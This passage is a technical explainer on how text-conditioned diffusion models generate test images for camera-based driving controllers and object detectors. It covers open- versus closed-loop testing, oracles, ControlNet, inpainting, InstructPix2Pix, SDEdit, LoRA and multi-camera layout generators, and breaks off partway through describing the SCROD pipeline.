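# Text-conditioned diffusion models for discovering failures of camera-based controllers

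## What is tested, and how a text prompt becomes a camera image

A camera-based controller, usually a neural network, turns camera images into steering, braking or motion commands. Cars and robots with such controllers encounter rain, low sun, unfamiliar roads and objects that never appeared in their training data, and nobody can photograph every such situation in advance. Since 2023, researchers have generated some of the missing images with text-conditioned diffusion models, which produce images from a written description. They generate the same road in fog, or the same tabletop under a different lamp, run the controller on the images and count its failures. A failure found this way is useful to an engineer only if the generated image still shows the intended scene and the controller would also fail on a real photograph of it.

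### A network that steers a car

A lane-keeping network is about the simplest camera-based controller. It takes an image of the road ahead and outputs a steering angle. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes the best-known one, NVIDIA's DAVE-2. It has nine layers and about 250,000 parameters, which is small by today's standards. The first layer normalises the image, five convolutional layers extract visual features, and three fully connected layers reduce those features to 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. On a straight road r is infinite, so 1/r is zero. The engineers trained the network to reproduce human drivers' steering, without any labels for lanes or road edges. On a typical drive near their New Jersey office, it steered about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another.

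The design is ten years old but is still used in tests. Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024) chose it as one of their four lane-keeping networks in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*.

Human drivers mostly stay in the middle of the lane, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of a car returning there from the edge. A network trained only on those recordings would let the car slowly drift off the road. Bojarski and colleagues therefore also trained the network on images that they had shifted sideways or rotated, each paired with the steering command that would bring the car back within two seconds.

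Many driving systems are instead modular, with a perception module that detects or labels what is in the image, a planning module that chooses a path, and a control module that carries it out. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 91 studies, distinguishes these from end-to-end systems such as DAVE-2. Because the perception module doesn't choose actions, its errors are missed cars, false alarms and wrong distances, and a tester has to check separately whether any of them would change what the car does.

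### When a wrong detection matters

Often it would not. Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, have a way of checking. They take the scene S that the perception module reports, add a hypothetical object at position x, and see whether the planner π now outputs a different action. The positions where it does form the set

Z(S) = { x : π(S ∪ {object at x}) ≠ π(S) }.

For a controller that only brakes, this set is a corridor in front of the car, which gets shorter once the car is slowing down. When the car is braking as hard as it can, the corridor is empty because no other object could make it brake harder. Missing a car outside the corridor is a perception error that doesn't affect the controller's action. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) gives a simpler example, in which missing an object behind the vehicle makes no difference to a planner that never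 reverses.

The direction of the error also matters. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (Tanaka, Minoda and colleagues, 2025) separates safe from unsafe misdetections. The planner tends to stop early if the module places a car nearer than it is, but may drive into the car if the module places it too far away or misses it.

The duration of a detection failure also matters. Most systems pass detections through a tracker, which remembers objects from earlier frames. In the stopped-car scenario of *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker drops an object only after nine missed detections in a row, and a crash follows only after five more, so a single miss on one generated image would be harmless. Even a longer gap does not always cause a crash. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025)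 reports simulated highway runs, with laser sensors instead of cameras, in which the vehicle ahead vanished from perception for more than 0.4 seconds. Collisions followed in 27.3% of the runs.

A system can also crash into objects it has detected. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) sorts the collisions of four planners by cause. Between 71% and 85% involved an object the system had detected, and only 10.6% to 20.7% involved one it had missed. A search for detector failures can therefore miss most of the ways a system crashes, while also finding many failures that never lead to a crash.

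### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test runs the controller on fixed images, and its output has no effect on the next image. In a closed-loop test, each command moves the vehicle or robot, and the next image shows the view from the new position. Open-loop tests are easy to run and repeat, and they are the only kind possible with a single generated image. However, they make a steering network look better than it is.

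*Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) measured how much too lenient open-loop testing is. The study tested three public steering networks, Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, on 90 scenarios generated in a commercial driving simulator. Each network first steered open-loop on the images from a scenario, and passed if its average steering error was below 2.5 degrees. It then drove the same scenario closed-loop, and passed if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane centre. The two limits correspond because a car that points 2.5 degrees off course for 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h travels 22.5 metres and ends up about one metre to the side.

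| Network | Passed both | Passed open-loop, failed closed-loop | Failed open-loop, passed closed-loop | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

The third column matters most. For Chauffeur, 57 of the 75 scenarios that looked acceptable image by image ended with the car too far from the lane centre. The opposite happened in two scenarios, both on short roads that ended before the car could drift far enough. In one scenario, the steering error stayed below one degree on every image, yet the car still went more than 1.5 metres off centre.

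This happens because steering errors can accumulate. A network that steers one degree too far left and then one degree too far right makes the car wobble, while one that always steers one degree too far left takes it out of the lane, yet both have the same average absolute error. Once the car is off centre, the training data may hardly cover what the camera sees, so the next error is likely to be larger. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that, in the worst case, an imitator's error when it acts can be exponentially larger, in the number of steps, than its error on the expert's own data, even in some seemingly benign settings. The shifted and rotated images in DAVE-2's training are one defence against this accumulation.

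The three networks date from 2016. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published open-loop and closed-loop benchmark results for more recent driving models. The traditional open-loop score, the distance between the planned path and the one a human drove, still did not predict closed-loop driving. Of seven models, the one with the smallest distance error had the second-worst closed-loop score. A newer open-loop score, which checks the planned path for collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress, ranked eight models in almost the same order as the closed-loop test (a rank correlation of 0.90), though eight is a small sample. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats open-loop scores as auxiliary because a test in which actions have no consequences cannot measure whether a controller recovers from its own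 mistakes.

### The conditions that road data and simulators leave out

Every driving system has an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which its makers intend it to work, such as types of road, regions, speeds, weather and times of day. Safety standards and regulations, including the United Nations rules on automated lane keeping, require testing to cover the ODD extensively.

Recorded road data gives patchy coverage. Ul Haq and colleagues examined the 5,614 frames of the public recording used to test many early steering networks and found only sunny weather. Larger datasets have more variety, but Gao, Piccinini and colleagues (2025) point out in *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving* that these datasets often lack rare and dangerous cases. Testers want those cases most, but collecting them on purpose is slow and sometimes unsafe.

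Simulators built on game engines solve the safety problem, but they can show only what a developer has modelled. The simulator that Baresi and colleagues used came with settings for time of day, rain, snow and fog, and adding another condition requires specialist work inside the engine. Even the existing settings can allow too many combinations to test. Ul Haq and colleagues described their scenarios with 32 settings, which allow more than 2³² combinations. At 20 minutes a run, one computer would need over 160,000 years to test them all.

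DeepRoad (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) and later TACTICS (2021) changed the weather in existing road images with generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network generates images while a second learns to tell them from real ones. Both tools needed a set of example images for each new condition. DeepRoad covered only heavy snow and hard rain, using 1,000 YouTube frames of each.

A text-to-image diffusion model removes that step. The model is already trained on a huge, varied collection of captioned pictures, so a tester who wants an image of a dust storm can type "dust storm".

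### From noise to picture

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, a program adds a random amount of noise to a picture, and a neural network predicts that noise. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between the predicted and the true noise. A network that predicts well at every noise level can turn pure noise into a picture by removing the noise bit by bit. The result resembles the training pictures without copying any of them.

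Doing this on full-size images is slow. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, moved the work into a compressed version of the image, the latent. They first train an autoencoder, a pair of networks of which one (the encoder) shrinks an image to a small grid of numbers and the other (the decoder) rebuilds the image from the grid. With a shrinking factor of 8, an image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 positions, a sixty-fourth as many. The diffusion model then learns to denoise such grids. Writing h for the grid, t for the noise level, c for the prompt and ε for the noise, the quantity that training makes small is the average of

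‖ ε − ε_θ(h_t, t, c) ‖²,

where ε_θ is the network's prediction. The price of the compression is some fine detail. That rarely spoils a picture for a human viewer, but a thin lane marking far down the road may be only a pixel or two wide.

Generating an image then goes as follows.

1. The computer fills the grid with random noise. The seed fixes which noise, so the same seed and settings give the same image again, and a new seed gives a new image for the same prompt.
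2. The network estimates the noise in the grid, given the prompt, and a sampling rule removes part of it.
3. Step 2 repeats, from the highest noise level down to none. Baresi and colleagues used 30 repetitions and found that more made the images no better, only slower.
4. The decoder turns the finished grid into pixels in a single pass.

The prompt enters in step 2, through a mechanism called cross-attention. A text encoder first turns the prompt into a list of vectors, roughly one per word. Inside the denoising network, every position in the grid produces a vector called a query, and every word produces two, a key and a value. The network compares each query with all the keys and mixes the values accordingly:

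Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V.

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and the softmax turns each position's scores into positive weights that add up to one. Suppose the prompt is "foggy mountain road", and a position near the top of the picture scores 2 for "foggy" and 0 for the other two words. The softmax gives the three words weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so the position draws mostly on "foggy". A position lower down may draw mostly on "road". *From Noise to Nuance* (2024) explains that the weights form a soft alignment between parts of the prompt and regions of the picture.

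The attention weights are soft, meaning that none is exactly zero, and the mechanism doesn't confine "mountain" to the background. This matters for testing because a new word in the prompt can change the shape of the road as well as the scenery.

### How strongly the prompt pulls

Plain conditioning often produces pictures that match the prompt only loosely. The standard remedy is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training they hide the condition from the network at random, some fixed share of the time, and put an empty one in its place. The same network thus learns to predict the noise both with a condition and without. At each denoising step the sampler obtains both predictions and moves from the second towards the first, and usually past it:

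ε_guided = ε(h, ∅) + g · [ ε(h, c) − ε(h, ∅) ].

The symbol ∅ stands for the empty prompt, and g is the guidance scale. With g = 0, the prompt has no effect. With g = 1, the result is the model's plain prediction for that prompt. Above 1, the sampler also moves away from what the model would have drawn without the prompt, which *Understanding Diffusion Models* (2022) describes in terms of probabilities. Ho and Salimans write the same formula as (1 + w) · ε(h, c) − w · ε(h, ∅), so their w is g − 1. Software and papers differ on whether they report g or w.

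Take one number in the grid. Say the network predicts noise of 0.20 there without the prompt and 0.30 with "dense fog".

| Guidance scale g | Calculation | Guided prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 + 0 × 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.20 + 1 × 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.20 + 3 × 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.20 + 10 × 0.10 | 1.20 |

The prompt changed the prediction by 0.10, and a guidance scale of 10 increases that difference to 1.00. The same multiplication applies at every position and step where the two predictions differ, so the fog becomes unmistakable. Ho and Salimans conditioned on class labels, such as dog breeds, and found that stronger guidance improved individual images but made the set of images less diverse.

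With low guidance, a "dense fog" prompt may produce an image with hardly any fog, so passing that test is no evidence that a controller can handle fog. High guidance makes images from different seeds more alike, so ten images may amount to fewer than ten different tests. It can also damage the scene. Baresi and colleagues observed that too high a text guidance scale could spoil the road, and they chose 10 for all three of their diffusion methods as a compromise between following the prompt and keeping the image intact.

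### One notation for the tests

Most of the methods fit a single scheme. A generator G takes a prompt c, a structural condition s and a seed z, and returns an image

x = G(c, s, z).

The structural condition s specifies the scene's geometry, which is hard to describe in text. It can be an edge map, an object layout, or a segmentation mask that labels every pixel as road, car, sky and so on. An added network such as ControlNet can make the generated image follow this geometry, or inpainting can preserve it by repainting only part of an existing picture. For the lane-keeping network, s might be the outline of a gentle right-hand bend, and the text prompt c might be "a coastal road at dusk, wet asphalt".

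The tester also sets a safety condition in advance. In an open-loop test, the condition could be that the steering angle is within 2.5 degrees of the correct one, and in a closed-loop test, that the car stays within a metre of the lane centre. A failure is a pair (c, s) for which the controller breaks the condition. The pair leaves out the seed because nobody can repair a controller for one pattern of noise. Testers often generate several images of the same pair with different seeds and count the failures. If the controller fails on nine of ten, dusk and wet asphalt on that bend are probably the cause, which suggests a systematic error. A single failure in ten may be due to an odd shadow in that image.

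A small number of passes is also weak evidence of a low failure rate. Ten passes out of ten, even with fully independent seeds, are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level.

Diffusion models that generate the trajectories of other road users are a different tool, because they produce no camera images. *Evaluation as Evolution* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses one to provoke collisions.

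### Knowing the right answer

Checking the safety condition above requires knowing the right steering angle for each image. A recorded road image comes with the angle the human driver chose, but a generated image has no such angle because no one drove through the scene. Software engineers call this the oracle problem, where an oracle is the rule that decides whether a system's response to a test was correct.

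Zhang and colleagues answered it in DeepRoad with metamorphic testing, a technique for programs whose correct output is unknown. One may not know the sine of some awkward number x, but sin(−x) must equal −sin(x), and a program that breaks this rule has a bug. The corresponding rule for a steering network π says that changing the weather in an image x should leave the steering nearly the same in the changed image x′:

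| π(x) − π(x′) | ≤ δ,

where the tolerance δ allows for harmless differences. The rule needs no human label at all. It also has holes. A network that steers wrongly in sunshine and equally wrongly in rain passes. The tolerance is a matter of judgement, and the results of Ul Haq and colleagues show how hard it is to choose, given that an average error below 2.5 degrees let through dozens of drives that went too far from the lane centre.

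The rule also assumes that the edit doesn't change the correct action. DeepRoad applied the rule to heavy snow, but Baresi and colleagues removed snow from their list of conditions because a slippery road may require a different steering angle even if its shape is unchanged. Removing it seems right, since a controller that steers or brakes differently on snow may be behaving correctly, and the rule would report it as faulty. Rain raises the same problem to a lesser degree, especially for braking. There can also be more than one correct action. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists penalising valid alternatives as one reason open-loop and closed-loop scores disagree.

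The oracle is easier to define for perception modules. If the layout s places a pedestrian somewhere in the image, a detector should report a pedestrian there. The oracle is also easier to define for closed-loop tests in a simulator, because the simulator records the car's position, so distance from the lane centre can be measured without knowing the ideal steering angle.

All of these oracles depend on the generator following the plan. Suppose the original road is straight but the generated one curves left, as happened in some of the images that Baresi and colleagues produced. A good controller steers left, and the oracle records a failure because the correct action on the original road was to drive straight. This is a false failure, because the image is invalid and no longer calls for the action that the test requires. The opposite mistake, a wrongly passed test, is harder to notice. If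 the generator leaves out the pedestrian, a braking controller that would have missed a real one drives on and passes.

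## Changing the scene while keeping the road

To avoid invalid images, testers fix the scene's geometry with a method other than prompting and use the prompt to change the rest. Depending on the method, they may fix outlines, a region of pixels, a rough copy of the whole picture or a 3D layout.

One photograph can be used to compare the methods. It shows a city street on a sunny afternoon, with a pedestrian stepping off the right-hand kerb and casting a shadow across the lane. The photograph comes with a box around the pedestrian, a mask of the road, and the driver's recorded action, which was to brake and keep straight. The tester wants an image of the same street at night.

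### ControlNet

*Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Rao and Agrawala, 2023) introduced ControlNet, a network that feeds a picture of the geometry into an existing image generator. The generator was Stable Diffusion, a public latent diffusion model. Its denoising network has an encoder half, which shrinks the grid in stages, and a decoder half, which enlarges it. ControlNet freezes the whole network, copies the encoder and the middle block, and trains only the copy.

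For one block F with frozen parameters Θ, input x and condition s, the output becomes

y = F(x; Θ) + Z₂( F( x + Z₁(s); Θ_copy ) ).

Z₁ and Z₂ are 1 × 1 convolutions, which mix channels at each position without using neighbouring positions. Z₁ turns the condition into a signal of the same shape as x. The copied block processes the sum of x and this signal, and Z₂ passes the result to the frozen network.

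All the weights in Z₁ and Z₂ start at zero, so at the first training step the added term is zero and the output is exactly Stable Diffusion's own. Random starting weights would add noise to every block, and training would alter the copied weights in response, even though they hold what the model learned from billions of images. Weights that start at zero can still be trained, because the derivative of a layer's output w · a with respect to w is a, which is not zero even when w is. The first step changes only Z₂, and from then on the training signal also reaches the copy and Z₁.

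When Zhang and colleagues replaced ControlNet's zero convolutions with randomly initialised ones, the model did no better than a simpler version with a single layer in place of each copied block. That version failed when the prompt was empty or incomplete.

ControlNet doesn't follow its condition perfectly. Its developers generated images from segmentation masks, ran a segmentation network on the results, and compared the recovered masks with the originals. They measured intersection over union (IoU), the area two masks share divided by the total area they cover. Real photographs scored 0.58 and ControlNet's images 0.35, slightly above the best earlier method at 0.31. Some of the gap may come from the segmentation network's trouble with generated images. Even so, a tester can't assume that a generated image matches its mask.

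### Edges, depth, masks and poses

*OmniControlNet* (2024) notes that the original design needs a separately trained ControlNet for each kind of condition. A tester therefore has to choose one or add the outputs of several. ControlNets trained for different conditions behave differently when applied to the photograph of the street.

- A Canny edge map draws a thin line wherever brightness changes sharply. It keeps the lane markings, the kerb and the pedestrian's outline, but also the outline of her shadow. At night the generator has to make something of that outline, perhaps a puddle or a patch of new asphalt.
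- A depth map gives the distance to each pixel. It keeps the shape of the road and the person and drops the shadow. It also drops the lane markings, because paint has no depth.
- A segmentation mask keeps the extent of the road and of the person. Markings survive only if the label set has a class for them, and two pedestrians who overlap become one blob.
- A pose skeleton fixes the position of the pedestrian's joints and leaves the street entirely free, so it's useful only alongside another condition.

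Zhang and colleagues demonstrate all four without ranking them. *X-Scene* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence from driving. They removed one condition at a time from a street-image generator and ran a segmentation model on the images. Removing the depth map lowered IoU by 1.6 percentage points for roads and 0.4 for vehicles. Removing the semantic mask lowered it by 0.7 and 0.9. Removing a map with the lanes and object boxes drawn in the camera's view lowered it most, by 3.1 and 2.5. The drops are small because the remaining conditions overlap, but someone testing lane keeping would benefit from drawing the lanes explicitly.

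With ControlNet alone, generation starts from pure noise, so the new image keeps no pixels from the afternoon photograph. The box and the road mask stay correct to the extent that the new image matches the conditioning input.

### Repainting everything but the road

Inpainting keeps pixels instead of outlines. A mask M marks the region to keep, and the model fills in the rest. In a simple version, which Yang and colleagues use to extend 3D scenes beyond their edges, the program combines two grids at every denoising step:

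h ← M ⊙ h_original + (1 − M) ⊙ h_model.

Here ⊙ multiplies position by position, h_original is the original with noise added to match the current step, and h_model is the model's partly denoised grid. The model's input includes the kept region at every step, so the model can generate surroundings that join up with it. Other inpainting models take the mask and the picture as extra inputs.

Baresi and colleagues took their road mask from the simulator, which labels road pixels exactly. For a real photograph, a segmentation network has to supply the mask, and its mistakes at the kerb carry over into the test. The latent grid adds some imprecision because each position covers 8 × 8 pixels, so thin markings are preserved exactly only if the program pastes the original pixels back at the end.

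Of the three methods that Baresi and colleagues compared, inpainting kept the road valid most often. In the night edit, however, either choice of mask causes a problem. If the mask protects only the road, the model paints over the pedestrian, and both her box and the braking command become wrong. If the mask protects her too, every label stays correct, but she and the road, which should be dark, remain sunlit under a black sky, and she keeps her afternoon shadow.

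Such an image can show whether dark surroundings distract a lane-keeping network, which should rely on the road, but not whether a detector finds pedestrians at night. The model may still alter the road itself by painting more asphalt beside it, which widens the road or adds a junction.

Outpainting is the same operation with a small kept region, such as a single car, around which the model invents a whole street.

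### Editing by instruction

InstructPix2Pix edits a photograph according to a written command, such as "make it night", without needing a mask. Brooks, Holynski and Efros (2022) trained it on generated examples because hardly any real pairs of pictures with a written edit between them exist. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 700 handwritten edits, then used it to generate more than 450,000 instructions from the captions of real pictures, each with a new caption for the edited picture. Stable Diffusion generated one picture from each original caption and one from the edited caption, sharing attention weights between the two to keep them similar. A filter kept the pairs whose visual change matched the change in the captions.

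The edited image depends on a photograph I and an instruction T, and each has its own guidance scale:

ε_guided = ε(∅, ∅) + s_I · [ ε(I, ∅) − ε(∅, ∅) ] + s_T · [ ε(I, T) − ε(I, ∅) ].

The first bracket is the change the photograph makes to the predicted noise, and the second is the further change the instruction makes. If both scales are 1, the formula reduces to ε(I, T), the model's ordinary prediction from the photograph and the instruction. To train one network to make all three predictions, the team hid the photograph in 5% of the examples, the instruction in another 5% and both in a further 5%.

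Suppose at one position the photograph shifts the prediction by 0.20 and the instruction shifts it by 0.10. With s_I = 1.5 and s_T = 7.5, the photograph contributes 0.30 and the instruction 0.75.

When the text scale is too high, the instruction can override the shape of the road. *Pinterest Canvas* (2026), which describes a commercial image editor, also reports occasional oversaturated colours at large scales. When the image scale is too high, the output stays close to the photograph, so a "night" picture may still show the afternoon. When it is too low, the output loses the subject. In *SynCDR* (2024), which turned bird photographs into paintings, some outputs at an image scale of 1 no longer showed the right kind of bird, and the team chose 1.2.

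Brooks and colleagues usually got the best results with a text scale of 5 to 10 and an image scale of 1 to 1.5, and they tuned both for each picture. Baresi and colleagues used a text scale of 10 with a fixed image scale of 2. The high image scale makes sense for a test in which the road matters more than the scenery. However, no fixed pair will suit all of thousands of frames, so each output needs checking.

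Newer editors change the formula. One variant in *Pinterest Canvas* computes two predictions per step instead of three and takes two-thirds of the time. *SPIE* (2025) adds a third scale for a reference image that sets the style, which would let a tester use a real night photograph to set the lighting.

InstructPix2Pix handles day-to-night edits well, and Brooks and colleagues show a cityscape edited to several times of day. The model is weaker at counting and placing objects, can't change the viewpoint, and sometimes alters more than it was instructed to. In the example, the street will probably keep its layout and the pedestrian will probably stay in place, but nothing enforces either, and a small figure can disappear when the scene is darkened.

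### Partial noising

Meng, He and colleagues (2021), in *SDEdit*, start the denoising partway. They add noise to an input picture,

x(t₀) = x_input + σ(t₀) · z,

where z is random noise and σ(t₀) its strength, and then run the usual denoising from that point down to zero. With t₀ = 0 the output is the input itself, and with t₀ = 1 it is an unrelated picture. In between, raising t₀ makes the result more realistic and less like the input. For rough colour sketches, values of 0.3 to 0.6 worked well. The method needs no extra training, and with a text-to-image model the prompt steers the denoising.

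Adding noise to an image and then denoising it with a new prompt is poorly suited to turning day into night. The noise is independent at each position, so it averages out over large areas: its mean over a patch of 64 by 64 positions has only 1/64 of the standard deviation at a single position. A bright sky therefore remains detectable at noise levels well above those that hide the lane markings. Enough noise for the prompt to darken the street will probably erase the details that the test depends on.

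Partial noising works better as a refinement after inpainting, which is how Baresi and colleagues use it. They add 50% noise to the inpainted picture and denoise it with a ControlNet that follows the edges of the original frame. The noise lets the model blend the preserved road into its new surroundings, while the edges keep the road's shape. Higher noise levels risk distorting that shape. On the night street, refinement would darken the sunlit asphalt and the pedestrian to better match their surroundings. It would also change the pixels that inpainting had preserved, so the labels would again depend on how well the model follows the edge map.

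### LoRA and the look of one camera

A general image model produces pictures that look like photographs from the web. The camera on a particular car has its own lens distortion, colours and mounting height, and perhaps a strip of bonnet at the bottom of the frame. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheap way to fine-tune a model on frames from that camera. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised it for language models, but it works on any layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. It leaves the original matrix W₀ frozen and trains a small correction:

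W = W₀ + (α / r) · B A.

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B is d by r and A is r by k, with the rank r much smaller than d or k. The constant α sets the strength of the correction. For a matrix of 1,024 by 1,024 and a rank of 8, training adjusts 16,384 numbers instead of 1,048,576. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unmodified model, as in ControlNet. After training, the engineer can add the correction to W₀ without slowing the model, and can later subtract it to recover the original.

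LoRA changes the style of the generator's output but does not preserve the scene's geometry, so a tester still needs a ControlNet or a mask to keep the street in place. It also learns whatever the training frames have in common. If the car recorded only in daylight, LoRA learns daylight as part of the camera's look, which weakens the effect of the word "night" in a prompt.

### From one picture to six cameras

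Many cars carry several cameras. The cars used to record nuScenes, a public driving dataset, have six. If a tester edits each view separately, a van that spans two views may be white in one and blue in the other. Layout-conditioned generators avoid this by taking a 3D description of the scene and producing all the views together.

*MagicDrive* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the design that later work followed. Its generator takes a road map seen from above, a 3D box and class name for each object, the position, direction and lens parameters of each camera, and a text prompt describing the weather and time of day. Each box is encoded as a vector and enters through cross-attention, like the words of the prompt. The road map enters through a branch similar to a ControlNet, which must learn how a map seen from above looks from the car. When the team drew the objects into the road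 map instead of encoding them as vectors, the IoU for vehicles fell from 27.1% to 5.5%.

To keep the views consistent, each camera's features also draw on those of its left and right neighbours:

h_out = h + Attention(Q, K_left, V_left) + Attention(Q, K_right, V_right).

This is the same attention formula that links the prompt to the picture, except that the keys and values come from the next camera, so the part of the van visible in one view can take its colour from the part visible in the other.

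Gao and colleagues then took a detector trained on real images and ran it on images generated from real layouts. Its mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed objects and false alarms, was 35.5 on the real images and 20.9 on the generated ones. Both tests used the same detector and layouts, so most of the drop comes from the generator. A tester who counted the extra misses would be reporting false failures. MagicDrive also made night images that were brighter than real ones, and could not produce weather missing from nuScenes.

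X-Scene adds a 3D stage between the text prompt and the images. A language model expands a short prompt into a detailed description. From this description, one diffusion model places the roads and objects, and a second fills a 3D grid whose cells record what occupies them. The system renders the grid into a depth map and a semantic mask for each camera, and a third diffusion model uses these to generate the images. The geometry is consistent across cameras because all the maps come from the same grid. The scenes are static, and generating video that responds to a controller's commands requires another kind of model.

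*FrozenDrive* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) aims to generate driving scenes in weather missing from the training data. Stable Diffusion can draw heavy snow, but it gradually loses that ability when fine-tuned on nuScenes, which has none. FrozenDrive therefore keeps Stable Diffusion's weights fixed and trains only a ControlNet and the small networks that encode its conditions. It processes the features of all six cameras together in the existing self-attention layers instead of adding new attention layers between cameras. It also includes features from the previous frame to keep the sequence consistent over time.

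To measure snow, the team used CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text. Real pictures scored 0.195 for snow in normal weather and 0.271 in snow. FrozenDrive scored 0.251, about three-quarters of the way from normal weather to real snow. MagicDrive-V2, a 2025 successor to MagicDrive built on a video model, scored 0.218. A version of FrozenDrive with trainable attention layers also produced only weak snow, so even a little extra training on road data can make a generator less responsive to unusual prompts.

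Jeong and colleagues also ran UniAD, a driving model that detects, maps and plans, on images generated from the nuScenes validation layouts.

| Images | Detection, mAP | Drivable area, IoU (%) | Planning error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 38.0 | 69.1 | 1.05 |
| MagicDrive | 12.9 | 51.5 | 1.22 |
| MagicDrive-V2 | 15.2 | 58.6 | 1.09 |
| X-Scene | 20.4 | 62.0 | 1.15 |
| FrozenDrive | 21.9 | 64.3 | 1.05 |

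FrozenDrive's lead over X-Scene is hard to interpret because its images had twice the height and width of X-Scene's in this comparison. In their own tests with another detector, Yang and colleagues raised X-Scene's score from 16.3 to 27.7 with the same increase in size. Resolution doesn't explain everything, since MagicDrive-V2 made the largest images of the four. The planning column deserves little weight because it is an open-loop distance and shows no difference between real images and ones in which the detector scores barely half as well.

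To redraw the pedestrian at night, a generator of this kind needs her 3D box, the road map and the camera's position. It uses none of the photograph's pixels, and her afternoon shadow disappears because the layout doesn't contain it. The box and the map remain correct by design, provided that the generator draws a recognisable person inside the box, which it often doesn't. UniAD's average precision for pedestrians was 44.0 on real images, 29.5 on FrozenDrive's and 17.6 on MagicDrive-V2's. For bicycles, which are rare in nuScenes, it fell from 36.1 on real images to 9.2 on FrozenDrive's, even though FrozenDrive's training gives rare objects extra weight.

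FrozenDrive's generated night scenes resemble real ones in ways that matter to a detector. Jeong and colleagues trained a driving model on scenes in normal weather and tested it on real night scenes, where it scored 6.6 mAP. Replacing some of the training scenes with FrozenDrive's night versions, while keeping the same labels, raised the score to 18.2. Using night versions made with a hand-written darkening filter instead raised it only to 7.4.

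### Why light and grip don't follow

A diffusion model learns which pictures are likely, and likely pictures often contain the right lighting effects. When Brooks and colleagues added a skyline to a photograph of a lake, the skyline's reflection appeared in the water, and FrozenDrive's night scenes have streaks of lamplight on the road. But none of these methods calculates where light goes, so nothing in them connects a particular lamp to a particular reflection, or turns a shadow when the light source moves.

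Lighting errors in the edited scene can change the result of a pedestrian test. On a real unlit street, a pedestrian is visible only where the headlights reach her. A generator given an outline or a box for a person tends to draw a visible person at any distance, which makes the image easier than the real night and lets a detector pass when it would have missed her on the street. An inpainted shadow that still points away from the daytime sun makes the image harder instead, because it adds a dark shape to the road that would not be there on a real night.

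Tyre grip isn't directly visible in an image. Darkness alone doesn't change it, but a night edit may well make the asphalt look wet. A car needs v² / (2μg) metres to brake to a halt, where v is its speed, μ the friction coefficient and g the acceleration due to gravity. At 50 km/h, that is about 14 metres with μ = 0.7, a plausible value for dry asphalt, and about 25 metres with μ = 0.4 for a wet road. The driver's recorded braking was right for the dry street but may come too late for the street in the edited image. The method of Baresi and colleagues deals only with what the image shows and doesn't model changes in friction or traction. Steering on a gentle bend is less sensitive to grip, so the command to keep straight usually stays correct after an edit that makes the braking label wrong.

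### The methods side by side

| Method | Input besides the prompt | What survives in the night street | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlNet with edges | Edge map | Outlines, and so roughly the box and road mask | Shadow outlines turn into objects or stains |
| Inpainting | Photograph and mask | The masked pixels and their labels | Sunlit road under a night sky |
| InstructPix2Pix | Photograph | Usually the layout, without any guarantee | Bent road, or a picture that is still daytime |
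| SDEdit | Photograph and noise level | Large shapes and overall brightness | Too bright, or markings lost |
| LoRA | Frames from the target camera | Nothing by itself; adds the camera's look | Learns daylight along with the lens |
| 3D-layout generators | Boxes, road map, camera poses | Box and map labels, across all cameras | Unrecognisable small objects, nights too bright |

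## Finding weak spots in object detectors

An object detector takes an image and returns boxes, each with a class such as "car" and a confidence between 0 and 1. Developers usually rank detectors by their mean average precision on COCO, a public collection of labelled everyday photographs. This average can hide a systematic error, which is a combination of attributes on which the detector consistently fails. Enlarging the test set is of limited help, because no collection of road photographs has several labelled examples of every combination. Five types of car in 11 colours, seen from 19 angles against six backgrounds, make 6,270 combinations. Adding a second car with its own type and colour raises the number to 344,850, even without varying position, size or weather.

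A generator that follows a layout can produce the missing examples. In principle, the tester can change one factor, keep the rest fixed and attribute any change in the detections to that factor. In *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) call this use of synthetic data a probe, and found that researchers have explored it far less than using synthetic data for training.

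### One car at a time

*Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline* (Boreiko, Hein and Metzen, 2023) is early work from Bosch and the University of Tübingen. The researchers first tried Stable Diffusion alone, with prompts such as "blue sports car rotated by 50 degrees", but the angle was usually wrong and the colour sometimes ended up on the background. They therefore built SCROD, a chain of models named after its five steps, each of which controls one or two attributes.

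1. Segment: a general segmentation model cuts a car of the chosen type out of a side-view photograph.
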